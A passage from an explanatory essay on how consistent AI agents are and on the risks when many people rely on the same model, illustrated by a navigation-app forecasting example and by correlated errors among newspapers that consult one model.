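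There is good evidence that agents' consistency lags behind their best performance, and that models are taking on more tasks where consistency matters. The evidence that reliability isn't catching up is weaker, since it comes mainly from one study of models that newer ones have replaced. Errors also aren't always worse when an agent acts without a person, because a company can limit the agent to reversible actions or require approval for payments.

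### When many people rely on the same model

As models improve, more people may come to rely on the few best ones, which would give those models more influence over the outcomes they predict.

The navigation app shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the delay on the bridge was 10 − 1.5 times the forecast, in minutes. Suppose that this holds when every driver uses the app, and that the response shrinks in proportion when only a share s of them do:

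delay = 10 − 1.5s × forecast

If the app always forecasts the last delay it observed, its forecasts converge only when fewer than two thirds of drivers use it (1.5s < 1). If half of drivers use it, the forecasts converge on 5.7 minutes. If 80% use it, they swing further from a self-consistent forecast each time. The app's method is the same in both cases, and it may have gained the extra users because its forecasts were accurate.

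When many people rely on the same model, they also make the same errors. Suppose five newspapers check a date with five independent sources, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. All five papers will get it wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If they instead ask one model that is wrong equally often and always repeats its answer, all five will get it wrong in one case in ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when employers all adopt the same algorithm to rank job applicants, the overall quality of their hires can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement each employer used before.

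The mathematics is sound, but the effect depends on a model's popularity, and capability matters only if it makes the model popular. Competition could keep any one company's performative power low, as it did for the two lenders, although rival models trained on much the same text might still share many errors. There is little evidence of actual influence. The search-engine experiment measured how much a change of layout affects clicks. An equivalent experiment for chatbots would have to vary their recommendations at random and track what people then bought, read or believed.
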